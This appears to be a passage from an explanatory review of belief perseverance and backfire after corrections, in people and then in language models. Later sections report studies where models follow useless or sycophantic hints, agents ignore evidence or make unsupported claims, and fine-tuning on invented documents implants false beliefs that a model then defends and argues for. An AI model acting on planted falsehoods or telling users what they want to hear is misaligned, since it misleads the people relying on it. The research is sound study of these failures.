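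Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested whether corrections backfire in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10, some important and some trivial, such as that the spread Marmite is made mainly of meat. One group read a correction after each claim and the other did not. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random only in the larger experiment.

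A person counted as backfiring on a claim if their belief in it rose by at least two points. On average, 12.7% of the corrected group backfired in the smaller experiment, compared with 24.0% of the uncorrected group. In the larger experiment, the figures were 14.1% and 24.8%. (The article's text swaps the groups for the second pair, but its wording and test statistic make the direction clear.) The corrected group did not backfire significantly more than the uncorrected group on any claim.

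The backfire rate ranged from 3% to 34% among claims in the larger experiment. One strong predictor was a claim's test–retest reliability, or how consistently uncorrected participants answered about it on the two occasions. People seemed to backfire more on less reliable claims, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73. The researchers measured reliability in the uncorrected group and backfire in the corrected group, so the same people's errors could not have affected both measures.

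The worldview route predicts that a claim's importance should matter, but importance had no significant relationship with backfire. The route also predicts more backfire for strongly held beliefs. One experiment found no such relationship, and the larger one found the opposite, with more backfire for claims that people believed less at the start. Random error would produce this pattern, because many low first answers are too low by accident and tend to rise the next time. Newer claims, and claims that gained most from repetition, backfired more, as the familiarity route predicts. But people's ratings of those claims were also the least reliable. After adjusting for reliability, only novelty still helped predict backfire, and only in one experiment.

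Many people have no settled opinion about Marmite and give whatever answer comes to mind, so even a well-written question about it can have low reliability. If their answer changed after a correction, it would look as if they had reacted to the correction when they had only answered twice without much thought.

The same team's earlier review covered 31 studies with 72 measures of belief, half of which were single questions. A single question is usually less reliable than a set of questions, because averaging several answers partly cancels their errors. Of the backfire effects, 81% appeared on single questions, including all of those attributed to familiarity.

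Nyhan and Reifler also used single questions, but they compared separate groups instead of asking the same people twice. In that design, individual errors average out in a large group but can shift a small group's average a long way in either direction. Such noise can't easily explain perseverance in the firefighter experiment, because it favours neither booklet and the two debriefed groups still differed by 1.3 standard deviations.

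### What may remain of backfire

Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, reviewed the later research and concluded that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice". He also argues that readers overstated the 2010 article's findings from the start. It reported that corrections can sometimes increase false beliefs among the group most inclined to hold them, but many people took this to mean that corrections generally make things worse.

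Corrections may still occasionally backfire under particular conditions. In *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers asked people which political issue they cared about most and used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write arguments against their position. People's attitudes became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. This result is weak evidence about sober factual corrections, because it concerns attitudes and because insults may provoke people for reasons unrelated to evidence. Guess and Coppock also cite a 2014 study in which correcting vaccine myths made people who were wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and a 2015 study that replicated the result. But people may become less willing to vaccinate without believing the myth more, for example if they accept that one fear is unfounded but remember others.

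More often, corrections wear off. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans said that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level. Nyhan attributes such reversals partly to forgetting and partly to politicians and media who keep repeating the false claim. Many people also never see the correction. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which these two problems could explain without any backfire.

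Some corrections last longer. In experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people corrected three weeks earlier still believed the false claims less than other people did on first reading them, by more than a standard deviation.

### Perseverance does not depend on backfire

Most of these studies compare people who saw a correction with people who saw only the claim. That is the right test for backfire, but measuring perseverance also requires a group that never saw the claim. Wood and Porter's finding that corrections lower belief therefore leaves open how much of the claim's original effect remains, from zero to almost 100%. The firefighter debriefing also lowered belief, but most of the effect remained.

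Nyhan also concludes that corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate but typically remove only part of the effect of misinformation, even when researchers measure belief immediately. Without the backfire effect, fear of making things worse is no longer a good reason to leave a falsehood uncorrected, but the estimates of how much belief survives a correction stay the same.

### Mandelbaum's case against the Bayesian mind

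Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, uses both perseverance and backfire to argue that people do not revise beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. Many cognitive scientists hold that the mind at least approximates the rule, and Mandelbaum mainly argues against the view that all mental processes do. He grants that mistakes alone cannot refute this view, because its defenders can blame limited memory or attention. A process that works as it should and still breaks the rule would refute it.

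He treats perseverance as a serious problem, but the decisive cases for him are those where people accept evidence against a belief and then hold that belief more strongly. Accepting that evidence counts against a claim means giving the evidence a likelihood ratio below 1, so the odds of the claim must fall whatever they were before. He does not rest his case on the finding that people's views become more extreme after mixed evidence, since a Bayesian can reply that people examine unwelcome studies more carefully and find more faults in them.

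Mandelbaum's main example is a 1975 experiment by Batson. Participants read an invented article about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the son of God. Believers who rejected the article did not change their minds, while those who accepted it as true believed more strongly that Jesus was the son of God. Mandelbaum attributes this to a "psychological immune system", which protects the beliefs people identify with from threats to their sense of self.

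Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, replies that this is very little evidence. Only twelve believers and eight nonbelievers said that they accepted the article, all from one youth programme for high-school girls in New Jersey, and nobody has meaningfully replicated the result. The participants also sorted themselves into those who accepted the article and those who did not, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Haydar also cites Wood and Porter, who found no similar case on 52 issues. Those issues were political, though, so their results do not refute Batson's finding about religious faith.

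The supporting examples have similar problems. Mandelbaum cites work in which people's opinions on gun control hardened against contrary arguments, but Guess and Coppock did not find this effect in a far larger sample. He also cites a count of 13 groups that predicted the end of the world, 12 of which recruited more eagerly after the date had passed, but he concedes it isn't clear that their members became more confident in the prophecy itself. According to Haydar, the death-penalty result of Lord, Ross and Lepper recurs when people report afterwards how their views have changed, but not when researchers measure those views before and after.

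Haydar suspects that partisans give many strong answers to show support for their side, because small payments for accuracy make their answers more moderate. Nyhan is more cautious about that evidence because payment may make people think harder or guess differently. He thinks false beliefs about the most prominent disputes are largely sincere, since payment reduces them only modestly.

Without backfire, Mandelbaum's argument has to rest on perseverance and similar failures to learn. Taylor and Ahn found one such failure in a 2012 experiment. Participants learned from 20 patient records that one fictitious disease predicted another, then saw 20 more records in which a third disease led to both. Participants held on to their first theory, and Taylor and Ahn could not reproduce this with any of the Bayesian models they tried.

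Mandelbaum's other main example is the firefighter studies, but he describes the participants as receiving evidence for the opposite relationship. In the 1980 experiments, they learned only that the original evidence was fictitious. He also says that most people have no prior opinion about firefighters, but the control group leaned towards risk takers. Even with both errors corrected, the results don't fit exact Bayesian updating, under which the two debriefed groups should have ended up with the same view.

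However, hardly anyone thinks people follow the rule exactly, since the calculations would be impossibly large. Mandelbaum himself says he can find no theorist who believes they do. Haydar defends a bounded version, in which people consider only a sample of the relevant evidence and most readily recall what they have used before. Someone who has just explained why bold firefighters succeed would keep recalling that explanation after the case studies were discredited. This fits the finding that people's beliefs about firefighters followed the arguments they could think of. But Haydar admits that researchers don't understand well what determines the sample, and until they can measure it independently, the account can be made to fit almost any amount of perseverance after the fact.

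The idea of a psychological immune system explains the same evidence less well. Such a system should protect beliefs that matter to people's sense of self, but the students kept theories about firefighters that they had held for less than an hour, and people who had received false low scores went on thinking they were bad at the task. Perseverance is still a good reason to doubt that people revise beliefs as an ideal reasoner would, but it gives little reason to think that they keep discredited beliefs to protect themselves.

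## Language models whose evidence is withdrawn during a conversation

A debriefing experiment on a language model would need three conversations. In the first, a researcher asks the model how likely it is that risk takers make better firefighters and gives it no evidence. In the second, the researcher gives it invented case studies before asking. In the third, the researcher gives it the same case studies, then tells it they were made up, and then asks. If the model's answer is 50% with no evidence, 80% with the case studies and 60% after the notice, then 10 of the 30 points added by the case studies remain, or 33%.

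An experiment in which evidence is withdrawn during a conversation would be easier to run on a model than on people, partly because the researcher could repeat each conversation hundreds of times.

Even so, no published study appears to run all three conversations. Most related studies give the model counterevidence, and some only remove the source of a claim. The difference can be hard to see because studies of counterevidence sometimes use the same terms as studies of withdrawn evidence. *CogBias* (2026), for example, uses "belief perseverance" for models that stick to what they learned in training when a document in the context contradicts it. The document is counterevidence, and the model may be right to resist it if the document is wrong.

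### How far invented evidence moves a model

A model's belief can persist after evidence is withdrawn only if the evidence changed that belief in the first place, so the size of the original effect matters. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Facade of Truth*, using 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. A third were obviously false, a third mixed true and invented details, and a third subtly distorted the original story. GPT-4.1 then wrote evidence for each claim over several rounds, with separate roles for drafting the evidence, finding conflicts with well-known facts, and rewriting the text to remove those conflicts.

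Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives the average ratings for the subtly distorted claims.

| Model | Claim alone | Claim with invented evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 |

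Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93%, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5's rating rose by about half the length of the scale. The quality of the evidence mattered a great deal, since evidence from an earlier method left GPT-5 at 1.72, slightly below its rating for the claim alone.

These shifts may be reasonable, since human experts judged 89.5% of the invented evidence credible, and a model that can't check a credible report should usually give it some weight. A test of perseverance would measure whether the shift remains after the model learns that the report is fake. Wan and colleagues ran only a similar test, in which another model inferred the deceptive intent behind the evidence and passed on a warning. The warning consistently reduced the shift in belief. It partly discredited the evidence, but it came before the model had settled on an answer,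 and an inference about someone's motives is weaker than an admission that the evidence is fake.

### Hints from a useless source

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) came closer to discrediting the evidence completely, although their notice also arrived with the evidence. They gave small models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". In other versions the hint came from the user's friend or dog. They ran each question 200 or 500 times per condition on Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B to estimate how often each model chose each answer.

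A hint raised the log odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same amount whether the model initially doubted or favoured it, so in terms of Bayes' rule, the models treated a hint as evidence with a roughly fixed likelihood ratio. The ratio was higher for hints from the professor than for hints from the dog, and almost the same for the dog and the friend. One Qwen answer included the reasoning "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

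Guo and colleagues then told the Qwen and Gemma models how accurate the source was. Suppose a source picks the right answer out of four with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. The likelihood ratio of its hint is then:

likelihood ratio = r ÷ ((1 − r) / 3)

A hint from a source that is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 7. At 25% the ratio is 1, so the model should answer as if it had never seen the hint. Below 25% the hint is evidence against the answer it suggests, and at 0% it rules that answer out. But both models chose the suggested answer substantially more often than they did without a hint, even when the stated accuracy was 25% or 0%. Some of this effect remained when the hint came from an openly malicious source or with an explicit warning not to trust it.

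The hint "the answer is not (X)" made the models choose X less often, so they could use negative information in a simpler form. They seem to have had trouble working out what a source's record implies about its hint. They may also have taken any mention of an answer as a sign of what the user wanted to hear.

Models do respond to a source's reliability to some extent. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source's wrong answer more often as its stated accuracy increased. Both findings can be true if a model's tendency to follow a source rises with the source's accuracy but starts too high. Models can also identify the more reliable source without giving it much more weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record 99% to 100% of the time, but swapping the two sources'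 records changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. Similarly, people in the warehouse experiments recalled the retraction but still blamed the paint.

### Corrections that arrive later

In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested nine models of up to 70 billion parameters, presenting the correction after the evidence, as in a human debriefing. A typical text was "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Ding then had the model continue "To confirm, the meeting is on" and compared the probabilities of the two days. In the control text, the first sentence was about a dinner on Thursday instead of the meeting, so the model had still seen the word "Thursday".

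In eight of the nine models, the odds of Thursday against Monday were higher after the corrected statement than in the control, by a factor of about 1.8 to 10. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they were lower. The old claim influences these models, but the odds don't show how often they would get the day wrong. If Thursday's probability rises from 0.1% to 1%, for example, the model will still nearly always say Monday.

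The correction also gives the model a new day for the meeting, so it is counterevidence. To discredit the first statement without contradicting it, the second sentence would have to be something like "Ignore that, I made it up", which should leave the model with no basis for naming a day.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, tested corrections in BeliefTrack, a set of puzzles in which a program can calculate exactly which conclusions the evidence supports. In one puzzle, the model has a list of possible rules and is told whether particular sets of three numbers obey the hidden rule. Suppose two of the candidates are "the numbers are in ascending order" and "the sum is greater than 10". If the model is told that 3, 8, 1 obeys the rule, it should drop the first candidate. If a correction later says that 3, 8, 1 breaks the rule, it should drop the second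 candidate and bring back the first. The other puzzle works the same way, with possible faults in an electrical circuit as the candidates and instrument readings as the evidence.

The correction replaces one item with its opposite, so it combines discrediting with counterevidence. Xu and colleagues counted three types of failure: changing an answer when new evidence only repeated the old (failed stay), not reaching the right answer after a correction (failed update), and changing a right answer because of irrelevant text, including pressure from the user or an authority (failed isolation). The table gives the percentage of puzzles on which each model failed.

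| Model and puzzle | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rules | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, circuits | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rules | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, circuits | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |

These failure rates are higher than they would be for a single conversation, because each model attempted each puzzle several times and one failed attempt counted as failing the puzzle. With three attempts, a model that failed 30% of attempts would fail about 66% of the puzzles. The model also had to name exactly the right set of candidates, so a failed update could be a logical error unrelated to the withdrawn item. Qwen3.5-9B failed almost half the puzzles in which it only had to keep its answer, which suggests that much of its difficulty was with the puzzles themselves. A better test of perseverance would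 compare a model's answers after the correction with its answers when it had seen only the corrected evidence.

The models failed to update more often when the correction came longer after the flawed item. People in the box experiment also did better when a retraction concerned the draw they had just seen.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was an instruction to keep a list of valid evidence, drop items that a correction invalidated, and restore any candidates those items had excluded. On the rule puzzles, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's failed updates from 60% to 69%. For the other, they trained the model further, rewarding answers close to the correct set, which cut its failed updates to 8%. A copy trained only on the circuit puzzles failed 34% of the updates on the rule puzzles, so part of the improvement carried over to a task it had not been trained on.

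### What rational revision requires

*AGM-Bench* tests models against AGM, the best-known formal theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The theory treats beliefs as a set of sentences that a person either accepts or doesn't, without probabilities. The benchmark covers six of the theory's rules, along with four rules by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl for revising beliefs repeatedly.

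| Rule | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new information. |
| Consistency | Don't end up with beliefs that contradict each other, unless the new information contradicts itself. |
| Inclusion | Don't add anything that the old beliefs and the new information don't imply together. |
| Vacuity | If the new information conflicts with nothing you believe, just add it and what follows from it. |
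| Extensionality | Respond in the same way to two statements that mean the same thing. |
| Preservation | Keep the old beliefs that the new information gives you no reason to drop. |
| Darwiche–Pearl 1 | If later information implies earlier information, end up where the later information alone would have taken you. |
| Darwiche–Pearl 2 | Do the same if later information contradicts earlier information. |
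| Darwiche–Pearl 3 | If the later information alone would have led you to believe the earlier, still believe it after learning both. |
| Darwiche–Pearl 4 | If the later information alone would not have led you to reject the earlier, don't reject it after learning both. |

The second Darwiche–Pearl rule is close to the baseline standard for debriefings because it treats an overturned claim as if it had never been received. But the rule applies only when new information contradicts the claim, so the benchmark tests how models respond to counterevidence. The original theory has a separate operation, contraction, for giving up a belief without adopting its opposite, which is closer to what people are supposed to do after a debriefing.

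Seven models attempted 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. They usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they systematically broke the inclusion and preservation rules. After several revisions in a row, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Models trained to reason step by step, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on a single revision but got worse faster than ordinary chat models as revisions accumulated.

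The dropped beliefs show why researchers should measure more than whether a model abandons a retracted claim. A model that discarded everything it had learned in the conversation would pass that test but be useless.

### Agents that ignore their own results

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a program that runs chemistry experiments. It may find evidence against its own hypothesis without anyone pointing it out. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and their colleagues studied how well agents use such evidence, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* (2026). They gave agents laboratory problems, such as working out which chemicals were in a mystery solution, and annotated every step of 619 attempts. They tested three language models in two agent designs, one that only provided tools and one that also prompted the model to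 explain its approach at each step.

The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made claims without any evidence in 53%. They used contradictory evidence to change their output 26% of the time. These results concern counterevidence rather than withdrawn evidence, since nobody told the agents that an earlier result was worthless.

The 26% figure is more useful than the 68% figure, which depends on how many results an agent receives. An agent with an 11% chance of overlooking each result would overlook at least one in about 69% of tasks with ten results. Krishnan and Jablonka's team had not yet run the benchmark on models trained specifically to reason.

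*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) looked at when such an error begins, using agents that did household tasks in a text-based simulation. An agent might see a knife on a counter and then go looking for a knife. In 100 such cases, the researchers asked the agent a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact at three points: before its last action, after the action but before it saw the result, and after it saw the result. Before acting, the agent favored neither answer. After acting, it strongly expected the wrong result. Seeing the actual result weakened this expectation a little but did not reverse it.

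When the researchers added a plain description of the true situation, the agent's answers became correct and it completed more tasks, so its reasoning was good enough to use the information. The experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, though, because Wang and colleagues chose cases in which an agent had already ignored something.

### A false claim without its fabricator

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, simulated a source that stops repeating a claim without retracting it. They used groups of six agents and instructed one agent in each to promote a false claim about something invented, such as a product that doesn't exist. The agents exchanged messages, searched a simulated web, and kept private notes. The instructed agent published articles supporting the claim, as did any other agent that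 came to accept it.

Yu and colleagues asked ten models about 540 such claims. Without any discussion or articles, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, average acceptance among the five other agents ranged from 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. It was 39.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 50.4% for GPT-5.5.

With two of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also removed the fabricator after the fifth round but left its articles online. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. Keeping the fabricator active added at most 2.6 points.

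The experiment only removed a source, which gave the agents no new information about the claim and no reason to revise it. The result therefore doesn't show belief perseverance. Likewise, a newspaper's closing is no reason to doubt its old reports. The experiment does show that stopping a disinformation campaign won't undo its effects, which matters in practice. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation into paid services that filled the web with promotional articles about a nonexistent fitness wristband, which several AI assistants later recommended.

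The same study is the most similar to the three conversations because it also tested corrections. Those tests appear to have used Qwen3-8B, since the 84.4% acceptance rate without any correction matches that model's average after the fabricator left.

| Condition | Agents accepting the claim | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, no discussion or articles | 4.1% | |
| Fabricator leaves, no correction | 84.4% | 100% |
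| Fabricator leaves, refutations appear on the web | 57.1% | 66% |
| Fabricator leaves, every agent receives a correction | 27.8% | 30% |

The baseline for the last column is acceptance of the claim alone. It is approximate, because it comes from a single question with no discussion or web search, and the agents might have accepted slightly more or fewer claims after talking among themselves without a fabricator. The corrections are also closer to counterevidence than to discrediting, since a refutation argues that a claim is false. An article announcing that someone had been paid to invent the product would be more like a debriefing. The two corrections may differ in effect only because a message reaches every agent, while an article has to turn up in a search.

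Telling agents from the start to think independently and judge the evidence lowered acceptance only from 84.4% to 79.7%. Telling people to be fair and unbiased also did less than asking them to consider the opposite.

A claim can also survive in text that doesn't endorse it. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four recent models write articles from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate reports over five rounds. In some runs the writers also received the previous round's articles, and in others they received more of the original reports. Reusing the articles increased the presence of complete false claims by 7.29 percentage points but reduced explicit endorsement by 8.33 points. A writer might turn "the launch was on Tuesday" into "some reports put the launch on Tuesday", and the next writer would still receive the wrong day. The experiment didn't include discrediting or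 correcting any claims, but its results suggest that researchers should check what a model passes on as well as what it accepts.

### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for belief perseverance in a language model is that the withdrawn evidence is still in its context. People forget the wording of a claim, but a model's context keeps every word until someone removes it. This explanation parallels the denial account, on which a denied claim stays in mind.

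Ding examined how the old text influences the answer. A model computes an internal representation of each word it reads, and later words draw on those representations through attention. The earlier representations don't change when a correction arrives. Ding blocked attention to particular parts of the text and found that Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B drew directly on the original statement. In the other six models, the old value reached the answer through the representations of words after the statement, including those in the correction, although the correction didn't mention Thursday.

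A related result comes from sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers first assume that the man hunted the deer, then have to drop that reading at "ran". In the models Ding tested, the abandoned reading still influenced how they completed later sentences, about three quarters as much as a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer. Replacing the representations of "the deer" with ones computed under the correct reading removed almost all of this effect in the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models.

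So deleting discredited text should work better than adding a correction, if the researcher also deletes everything the model has written or read since. But models seem able to learn to set aside discredited text that they can still see. In BeliefTrack, the models made far fewer errors after extra training, even though the flawed evidence stayed in the context.

A second possible cause is the model's own earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models the same question twice, sometimes hiding the first answer, which is impossible with people who remember answering. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer, and less willing to change it, when they could see that they had given it. But they gave too much weight to advice that disagreed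 with them. This advice was counterevidence of varying quality and did not discredit any earlier evidence.

This resembles the explanation account of human perseverance. Students in the second firefighter experiment held on to the discredited theory more strongly if they had written an explanation of it. A model that writes out its reasons leaves them in its context, where they can support the conclusion after the original evidence has been discredited. None of these studies varied whether a model wrote an explanation before its evidence was discredited. Researchers could easily do this, and could also delete the explanation afterwards to see whether the model still held the conclusion.

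Whether a model stands by an earlier answer depends on how strongly its internal states support that answer, as well as on seeing it in the conversation. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) adjusted those states directly. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1-8B normally stopped after its answer, without reconsidering it, in 74% of cases. Pushing the model towards treating its answer as true raised this to 99%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 0.2%. The text of the answer was the same in each case.

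The other explanations proposed for people are harder to apply to models. A gap in the story can't explain Ding's result, because the correction supplied the missing day and the old day still had an influence. None of the experiments gives evidence that models want to keep a belief. The explanation based on difficulty fits better, because both people and models did worse when they had to go back further to undo something.

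A model may also have good reason not to fully accept a notice that a document is fake, since anyone in a chat can type one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that the official output of a lookup tool influenced models especially strongly, much more than a user's own opinion did. If a user then claims that the tool's output was invented, the model could be justified in still partly believing it. A three-conversation experiment would need to vary who gives the notice and how they know, as Ecker and Antonio did with retractions.

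### Newer models

Most of the evidence about withdrawn or corrected claims comes from small models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The largest in Ding's experiment had 70 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues' models had two or three billion. Xu and colleagues found substantial errors in GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, but tested them only on 135 rule puzzles with irrelevant text added. Yu and colleagues included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 in the first stage of their simulation, but tested the removal of the fabricator only on the two small models.

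In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read up to 16 real experimental results from biology, one at a time, and estimate the probability that a hypothesis was true. The models ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. They also changed their estimates by more than the results justified.

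Nobody withdrew a result in that experiment, and overreaction doesn't settle what would happen if someone did. A model that gives a new finding too much weight might also give too much weight to a notice that the finding was fabricated, or it might have a larger change to reverse. Testing this would only require adding a message after the last result saying which earlier results were fabricated. The model's estimate should then match the one it gives when it has seen only the remaining results.

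## False and retracted claims in a model's training data

A model can reread a false claim and its correction when both appear in a conversation, but after training on them it has only parameters adjusted to make the words of both more probable. The training procedure treats a warning beside the claim as more words to predict and does not mark it as a comment on the rest of the text.

A claim and its retraction often appear in different texts. A model may be trained on a scientific article, press reports about its finding and later papers that cite it, while the retraction appears only in a short notice on the journal's website. The model can use the retraction only if training links the notice to the finding, and most texts that repeat the finding don't mention the retraction.

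### Documents that carry their own warnings

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) studied an easier case, in which every false text comes with a warning. They found that fine-tuning a model on such texts still teaches it the false claims, an effect they named Negation Neglect.

The researchers invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They generated about 10,000 documents for each claim that treat it as true, such as Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. They added several sentences before and after each document, stating that its contents were false and that nobody should believe them. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each claim.

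The belief rate is the percentage of answers that treat a claim as true. It is based on 50 questions about each claim, including open questions, fill-in-the-gap questions, and questions meant to catch a model that was only repeating the claim. The table gives the averages for one model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

| What the model had seen | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| None of the documents | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the documents without warnings | 92.4% |
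| Fine-tuning on the documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in its context, no fine-tuning | 15.3% |

About 96% of the documents' effect remained despite the warnings, calculated as (88.6 − 2.5) ÷ (92.4 − 2.5). The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt (last row). Every model the team tested, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, showed Negation Neglect.

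Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, wonders whether the warnings fail because they are much shorter than the documents. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the belief rate was about the same when Mayne's team put a denial before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Other labels did no better. Training a smaller Qwen model on documents that called the claim fictional, or gave it a 3% probability of being true, raised belief from 12% to more than 97%.

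Two changes did help. Adding the true version of events, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, lowered the belief rate to 39.9%. Denying the claim inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", lowered it to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. The documents with these denials were new and described the claim as a myth, so they also lacked a long story in which it was true. The absence of that story may matter as much as the position of the word "not".

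The 7% came from a claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was a dentist. After training on thousands of statements that he was not one, the model denied it in open-ended answers but still filled in blanks with "dentist", much as Wegner's account of denial would predict. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%.

### Two ways to predict the same document

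Mayne and colleagues point out that a model can predict these documents well in two ways. It can represent the claim as true, so that the rest of the story follows, or represent it as false and learn that such documents still contain the rest of the story. They argue that training favours representing the claim as true.

Researchers trained a model on documents about a 2015 eruption of Mount Vesuvius, which never happened. They also trained it on answers to 150 open questions. The answers either denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents as well as a copy trained without those answers, but it still denied the eruption. This model could therefore learn to predict the documents without believing what they claimed. When the researchers dropped the answers and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly.

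The experiment shows that training has this preference but not where it comes from, though a short follow-up gives a hint. The researchers put a paragraph describing the claim in the model's context during training, without training the model to predict it, and the model didn't come to believe the claim at all. Presumably the model didn't need to store the claim in its parameters because it could read it in the context.

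Penman found Negation Neglect in a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using a different measure, the share of answers that identify the claim as fictional. Across four sets of claims, this share was 0% to 22% for models trained on documents with warnings and 1% to 30% for models trained without them. He then built a module that alters the adjustments training makes, so that the model learns a document's content together with its status as fiction. Models trained this way called the claims fictional in 76% to 94% of answers, although their documents carried no warnings. Another method, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has a notice in its context saying the claims are fictional, reached 95% and 100% on the two sets he tested. A model's parameters can evidently store both a claim and the fact that it is false, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably store both.

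Models correctly identify Harry Potter as a fictional character, which seems to conflict with these results. One likely reason is that their original training data contains many texts that plainly call him fictional, which work like a denial inside the sentence. The experiments also differ from original training because they use thousands of documents about a single claim. They show what happens when a warning label is the main sign that a text is false, but nobody has measured how often that is the case in ordinary training data.

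### Telling a model that its training was false

Teaching a model a false claim and then telling it that its training was false is closer to a debriefing. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 documents supporting the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, such as a golfer's supposed decision to stay out of a new league, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

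Before asking about a claim, the researchers told the model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly. The trained model also kept most of the claims through four turns of argument with a second model that pointed out contradictions, and it sometimes tried to persuade the second model with details from the invented documents. Its belief in the absurd claims was easier to undo. When the researchers instead put the claim in the model's instructions, without any training, belief often collapsed under the same pressure.

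This resembles perseverance, but the notice didn't identify the false belief. People in Greenspan and Loftus's experiments also kept false details that a debriefing didn't identify. A model can detect a false law of gravity by reasoning from first principles, but it can't work out what a golfer decided in 2022 that way. For a claim like that, relying on its training was about the best the model could do. A stricter test would tell the model which claim the researchers invented, then compare its answers with those of the original model.

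### Retracted papers

Retracted research is the most common real example of training text that was later discredited. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) collected 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. They chose the articles with the most attention online to maximize the chance that the model had been trained on text about the problems. They asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of each article 30 times from its title and abstract.

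None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles had average scores between 3 and 4, where 4 means world leading. The model's training cutoff can't explain this, since only eight of the articles drew their first serious criticism after it. The researchers also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13, so the model did respond to a retraction in its context.

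In a second test, the researchers extracted 61 claims from the retracted articles, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. The model called the claim true or consistent with research in 53% of its answers, called it partly true in 13%, and explicitly called it false in 1%. It endorsed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah that rests on a forged fossil and a paper retracted in 2012. It was more careful about several claims on COVID-19.

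The study has no baseline, so these percentages don't show how much of a paper's influence remained after its retraction. Some of the claims might sound plausible to a model that had never been trained on the papers.

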